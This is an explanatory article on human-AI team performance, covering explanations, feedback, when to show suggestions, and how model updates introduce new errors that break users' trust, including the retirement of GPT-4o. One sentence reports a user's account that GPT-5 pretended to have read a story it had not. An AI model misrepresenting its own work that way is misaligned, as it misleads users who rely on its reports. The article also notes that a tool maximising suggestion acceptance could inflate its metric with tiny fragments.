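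Feedback may also affect whether explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. When the AI gave explanations, teams without feedback fell 0.31 short of the better partner, while teams with feedback beat it by an estimated 0.30. The second estimate rests on 24 results and is compatible with no gain. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. If feedback does help people use explanations, the 2021 experiment tested explanations under favourable conditions, because participants saw after every answer whether they were right. Explanations would probably do worse in a hospital,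 where feedback is slow and unclear.

### What a team needs in order to win

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a team beats both the person and the AI working alone on yes-or-no decisions. If the team keeps every answer that the two agree on, the person must override more AI mistakes than correct AI answers. After seeing the AI's advice, she must also drop more of her own mistakes than her own correct answers. The first difference is the team's lead over the AI, and the second is its lead over the person.

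They applied this to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The team beat both partners in three, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better. The counts for one study of each kind show what went wrong:

| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
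| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Team | 77% | 80% |
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor ended up right | 46 of 284 | 827 of 1,078 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor stayed right | 202 of 223 | 954 of 1,494 |

In all four failures, doctors stuck with most of their initial mistakes when the AI had the right answer. Those reading knee scans took the AI's correct advice in only 16% of the cases where they had started out wrong, though they kept their own right answer 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Asking for the person's answer first, as Bansal and colleagues suggested, may protect against over-reliance but make people even less likely to accept correct advice.

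Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formal argument that if a person's and an AI's errors overlap too much, no rule that combines only their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for this limit applies to partners who are barely better than chance, so it is of little use to a hospital. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why partners make different errors: they have different information or different abilities. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and some participants also saw a photograph of the house. Teams in which the person saw the photograph beat both the person and the AI working alone.

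A person can also improve on a stronger AI. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, asked 69 people in a classroom experiment to decide how much stock to order. A language model with access to a standard ordering formula scored 0.482 alone, where a higher score means more profit. People who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before placing the order scored 0.534, about 11% more. With only the formula's recommendation, people scored 0.466. Nobody played without any help, but unaided people would probably have scored lower. The participants added most when the model got the situation wrong, for example by not detecting that a shipment had been lost. When people had less control, and only gave occasional guidance to a model that placed the orders, the score fell to 0.464, below the model's score alone.

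People and AI also answered more accurately together than either did alone in the trivia tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams of experienced players first answered a question themselves, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI agents before giving a final answer. The share of final answers that were wrong fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. The organizers had commissioned questions on which each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses, so teams will gain less from AI on ordinary tasks.

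When the people and the AI disagreed in the tournaments, using the AI's stated confidence to choose an answer worked hardly better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question, which players could check, helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Adding a second AI sometimes did harm. When one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Showing confidence is a sensible default if the builder has tested that it is calibrated, but the 2021 result doesn't support showing it without that test.

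### Whether to show anything

Every recommendation takes time to read, so the builder should first decide whether to show it. Mozannar, Bansal, Adam Fourney and Horvitz studied this question with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code whenever a programmer pauses. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), they had 21 programmers complete a task with Copilot and then label what they had been doing in recordings of the session. The programmers spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and accepted only about a third of them.

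The follow-up, *When to Show a Suggestion?* by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), treats the choice as a calculation of time saved. In simplified form, a suggestion is worth showing if

*p* > (*V* + *L*)/(*W* − *E*)

Here *p* is the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion, *V* is the time she spends checking it and *L* is the time she waits for it. *W* is the time she would need to write the code herself, and *E* is the time she needs to fix the suggestion after accepting it. If checking takes 5 seconds, waiting 1, writing 40 and fixing 10, the tool should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 6/30, or 20%. This formula counts the time that even good advice takes, whereas the 2020 acceptance rule treated accepting advice as effortless.

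The researchers couldn't predict these times well, so they predicted only acceptance, using 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. One model makes a prediction from the code so far. If that prediction is clear enough, the system decides whether to hide the suggestion before Copilot generates it. Otherwise, a second model makes a prediction from the finished suggestion. On past data, this system could have hidden 25% of suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. It could have hidden 53% if the builder allowed more errors, but by the paper's figures that would have removed about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub has put a simple version of the idea into Copilot. The study didn't test whether hiding suggestions makes programmers faster.

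The programmer's current activity also helps predict whether she will accept a suggestion. Using data from the 21 labelled sessions, a model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the code and her recent actions. When it also had her label for what she was doing, such as thinking about new code or looking something up, it was correct 84% of the time. An ordinary coding tool doesn't have those labels.

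Maximizing acceptance is risky, though. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of each solution to suggest. When at least the first line was already in place, the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance was no more than the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token (a word or symbol). A short fragment is less likely to contain a mistake, so programmers are more likely to accept it. A tool that chose suggestions this way could raise its acceptance rate while interrupting the programmer many more times to deliver the same code.

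## Updating a model that people have learned to rely on

After an AI is updated, a doctor may not find out that her mental model of it is out of date until she has followed some bad advice. To study this problem, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which people learn an AI's weaknesses from scratch.

### Learning where an AI fails

In the game, CAJA, a player on an assembly line decides whether each object is defective. An AI named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but pays nothing. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong. The game sets the correct answers at random, so players can't learn to do the job themselves. They can only learn which objects Marvin gets wrong, such as every small circle.

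Marvin is initially right 80% of the time, so a player who accepts everything earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round on average, the same as a player who always computes. A player who knows the error boundary accepts only the correct 80% and earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used CAJA to find out which mistakes people can learn to expect. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two kinds. Scores generally fell when objects had more visible features, because players had more possible patterns to consider. One player whose Marvin failed on small circles first learned to override it for small red ones. She then lost money on small blue ones, and made several more mistakes before she worked out that colour didn't matter.

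Consistent mistakes were also easier to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of one kind of object and right about everything else, more players made the best choice as the game went on. When it was wrong about 85% of one kind and 15% of everything else, the share making the best choice stayed close to half. But players had little to gain from learning that last pattern, since accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns only 1 cent a round.

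Each version of the game had 25 players. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which left about 19 per version. Some of the dropped players had probably tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

### When the model changes

For the update experiment, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) summarize in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, people played 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The players were in three groups:

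- **Same error boundary:** Marvin still failed on the same kind of object.
- **Compatible update:** Marvin failed on a narrower kind, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so it made no new errors.
- **Incompatible update:** Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right.

The compatible update raised team scores. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate. Scores dropped after the change and then settled as players learned the new pattern.

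A better model can hurt the team's performance so much because of the game's payoffs. The table shows average earnings per round, in cents, for a player who had learned the old error boundary perfectly.

| | She keeps her old mental model | She learns the new error boundary |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.2 | – |
| 85% accurate, no new errors | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 85% accurate, all errors new | 0.2 | 3.4 |

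In 100 rounds, she accepts the 80 recommendations that the old Marvin would have got right. If the update adds no new errors, all 80 are still right and she earns 320 cents. If all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors are new, they all fall among those 80, and she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. She would earn 100 cents if she ignored what she had learned and accepted every recommendation.

A participant who learns the new boundary earns only 0.2 cents a round more than she did before the update. With 75 rounds left, she would have to learn it within four rounds to come out ahead, but Marvin makes a mistake only about once in seven rounds. Over thousands of rounds, she would earn more with the more accurate model, so the experimental result depends on the game being short as well as on the heavy penalty for mistakes. Even with the compatible update, she earns nothing extra until she notices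 that Marvin has improved on objects where she still overrides it.

### Counting new errors

The compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right. In the worst case above, the new Marvin keeps 65 of the old one's 80 correct answers, for a score of 0.81.

That is the lowest score possible at these accuracies. Let *p*₁ be the old model's accuracy and *p*₂ the new one's. The new model errs on a share 1 − *p*₂ of all cases. At worst, all of those errors fall on cases the old model got right, so both models are right on *p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂) of the cases. Dividing by *p*₁ gives the minimum:

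(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)/*p*₁

If this is negative, the minimum is 0. A score of 0 means the new model fails on everything the old one got right, which is impossible if their accuracies add up to more than 100%. Bansal and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the score is 0 when all the errors are new.

The correction matters because a high compatibility score can hide a bad update. In one example, a hospital replaces a 95% accurate model with a 98% accurate one. The score can't fall below about 0.98, even if every remaining mistake is new to the doctor. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. This measure falls to 0 when all the errors are new.

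They also found that retraining a model on the same data introduces new errors. They trained pairs of simple credit-risk models, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Both models in a pair were about 70.5% accurate, but the second was wrong on 5.5% of the cases the first got right, and about 22% of its errors were new. Developers can use a test like this to measure how many new errors come from retraining alone.

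### Retraining with the old model in mind

Ordinary retraining doesn't take the old model into account. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new models were better at ranking cases by risk, but their average compatibility scores with the old models ranged from 0.40 for a linear model to 0.76 for a small neural network, both on the hospital data.

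A score as low as 0.40 can't occur if both models are right on more than 62.5% of cases. For two models that are each 95% accurate, the lowest possible score is about 0.95. So these results don't mean that an accurate medical model, once updated, is likely to get wrong more than half of the cases it used to get right.

To reduce new errors, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

new loss = *L* + *w* × *D*

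*L* is the log loss. *D* equals *L* on cases the old model got right and 0 on the rest, so with *w* = 1 those cases count double. The researchers also tried two penalties based on imitation. One pushes the new model's probabilities towards the old model's on every case, which teaches it the old mistakes too. The other, "strict imitation", does this only on cases the old model got right.

A developer can train with several values of *w* and plot each model's performance against its compatibility score. The curves were fairly flat at first, so the developer could avoid some new errors with little loss in performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more. The researchers tested the penalty only on datasets and tested people only with Marvin's invented errors, so they didn't show that a model trained this way helps its users.

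The penalty also treats all users alike, although a doctor who sees mostly elderly patients will rarely encounter new errors about young patients. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight to cases from one user's history, choosing the weights that worked best on some of that user's data. This improved the tradeoff between performance and compatibility by around 20% on average. In a test on ten students, the tradeoff improved by more than 300% for one and got slightly worse for three. The model predicted whether the students would answer questions correctly, so the "users" were the people it made predictions about, and none of them had to decide whether to trust it.

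### Noisy data and systems with several parts

Developers often improve a model by adding a large amount of cheaply labelled data. If the wrong labels are concentrated in one area, overall accuracy can rise while accuracy in that area falls. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this with a program that reads characters on expense receipts. In their example, a finance department checks the program's output against a list of fake company names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros.

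They trained a new version on five times as much data, but swapped some labels between the digit 0 and the letter o, and between i and l. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. From the accuracy on each character, they estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke", another fake name, rose from 55% to 86%. The compatibility score was still 0.89. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell sharply, although they hadn't changed any of its labels, so checking only the characters with suspect labels would have missed that drop.

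Checking accuracy for each possible answer can also miss a problem with an update. When the researchers reversed the labels on slightly under half of the comedy reviews in a film-review dataset, the new model got better at recognizing both positive and negative reviews overall but worse at judging comedies. Comedies made up about 60% of the reviews that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. A builder could find this pattern by looking through the new errors, without having thought to check comedies.

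The retraining penalty partly made up for noisy labels. When the researchers swapped some labels between pictures of cars and trucks, the penalty raised both accuracy and compatibility, probably because the old model's predictions didn't match many of the wrong labels, so those labels got no extra weight. Accuracy on cars and trucks was still lower than it would have been with clean data.

### New errors in language models

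Companies now replace language models every few months, and people who build on them face the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, then compared the grades with human ones.

With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. The newer model misgraded about half of the passages that its predecessor had graded correctly, or 28% of all passages. (The paper calls the 28% a share of the predecessor's correct grades, but that doesn't fit its accuracy figures.) The same update slightly improved accuracy with a different set of instructions, which broke the task into questions. Instructions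 tuned to one model can go out of date when the model changes, much as a user's mental model does.

Smaller updates caused fewer new errors. With the first set of instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong only about 5% of the items that 3.7 Flash had graded correctly. Even so, a better average didn't guarantee that a newer model would keep the older one's correct answers.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked whether a model's confidence could warn people about new errors. They studied five updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points, but every update introduced new errors. They compared the new model's confidence in randomly chosen new errors with its confidence in correct answers it had kept from the old version. It was less confident in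 the new error in 82–85% of comparisons on a multiple-choice test, but only 57–68% on a hard mathematics test. Chance would give 50%.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This raised accuracy on programming problems by 1.8 points in one case, but brought no clear gain in the other two examples they highlight, because the old model also fails on some requests that the new one gets right. The approach also requires keeping both models running.

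### The removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had promoted GPT-5 as better at programming and less prone to making things up (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Many users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

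Some users complained about new errors. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction and found that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't. Others complained about style. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." A compatibility score counts only right and wrong answers, so it would not reflect that complaint.

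Lai analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some posts did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they don't show how common either reaction was among ChatGPT's users. Complaints also don't establish what changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder and traced the difference to something other than empathy.

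Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. Even after GPT-4o returned, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. A user who doesn't know which model is answering can't apply what she has learned about either.

### Releasing an update

Before an update, the builder should run both models on the same labelled cases and count the new errors separately for each group of users, such as the doctors in each clinic. New errors matter most on cases where those users trust the AI, because they will override it on the others. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview* describes Microsoft's free software library, which calculates both compatibility measures, charts how the two models' errors overlap, and includes the retraining penalties.

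A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it with a penalty. If the provider offers fixed versions, the company can stay on the old one until the new one passes its tests. But according to Wu, OpenAI never released a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had known, and it withdrew developers' access to the changing version in February 2026.

A builder who can retrain has to choose the penalty weight. Suppose that in CAJA, a high weight gives a model that is 83% accurate with no new errors, and ordinary retraining gives one that is 85% accurate with only new errors. If players keep their old mental model for 50 rounds, they earn 150 cents more over those rounds with the compatible model. Once they have learned the new error boundary, they earn 0.08 cents more a round with the ordinarily retrained model, so making up the difference takes another 1,875 rounds.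 A high weight therefore makes sense when updates are frequent or mistakes have serious consequences. If a model will stay in use for years, the builder should probably accept some new errors and help users learn where they occur.

The quickest way to help users adjust to an updated model is to tell them what changed. Telling a doctor that the model is now less reliable for patients over 80 could save her months of learning this from its mistakes. She also needs to hear where the model has improved, or she will keep overriding good advice. But the CAJA results suggest that telling users works only if the new errors follow a simple pattern. Bansal and colleagues recommended explaining updates to users but didn't test it.

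When an update's new errors are too scattered to describe, the AI's confidence score may be the only warning users get. Users need no retraining to use it, but the builder has to recheck its calibration after every update. CAJA players had no confidence score, so the experiment may overstate the harm an update does to users who have one. The score could still be a weak safeguard for a doctor who has learned to trust the model on elderly patients, since she may no longer look at it.
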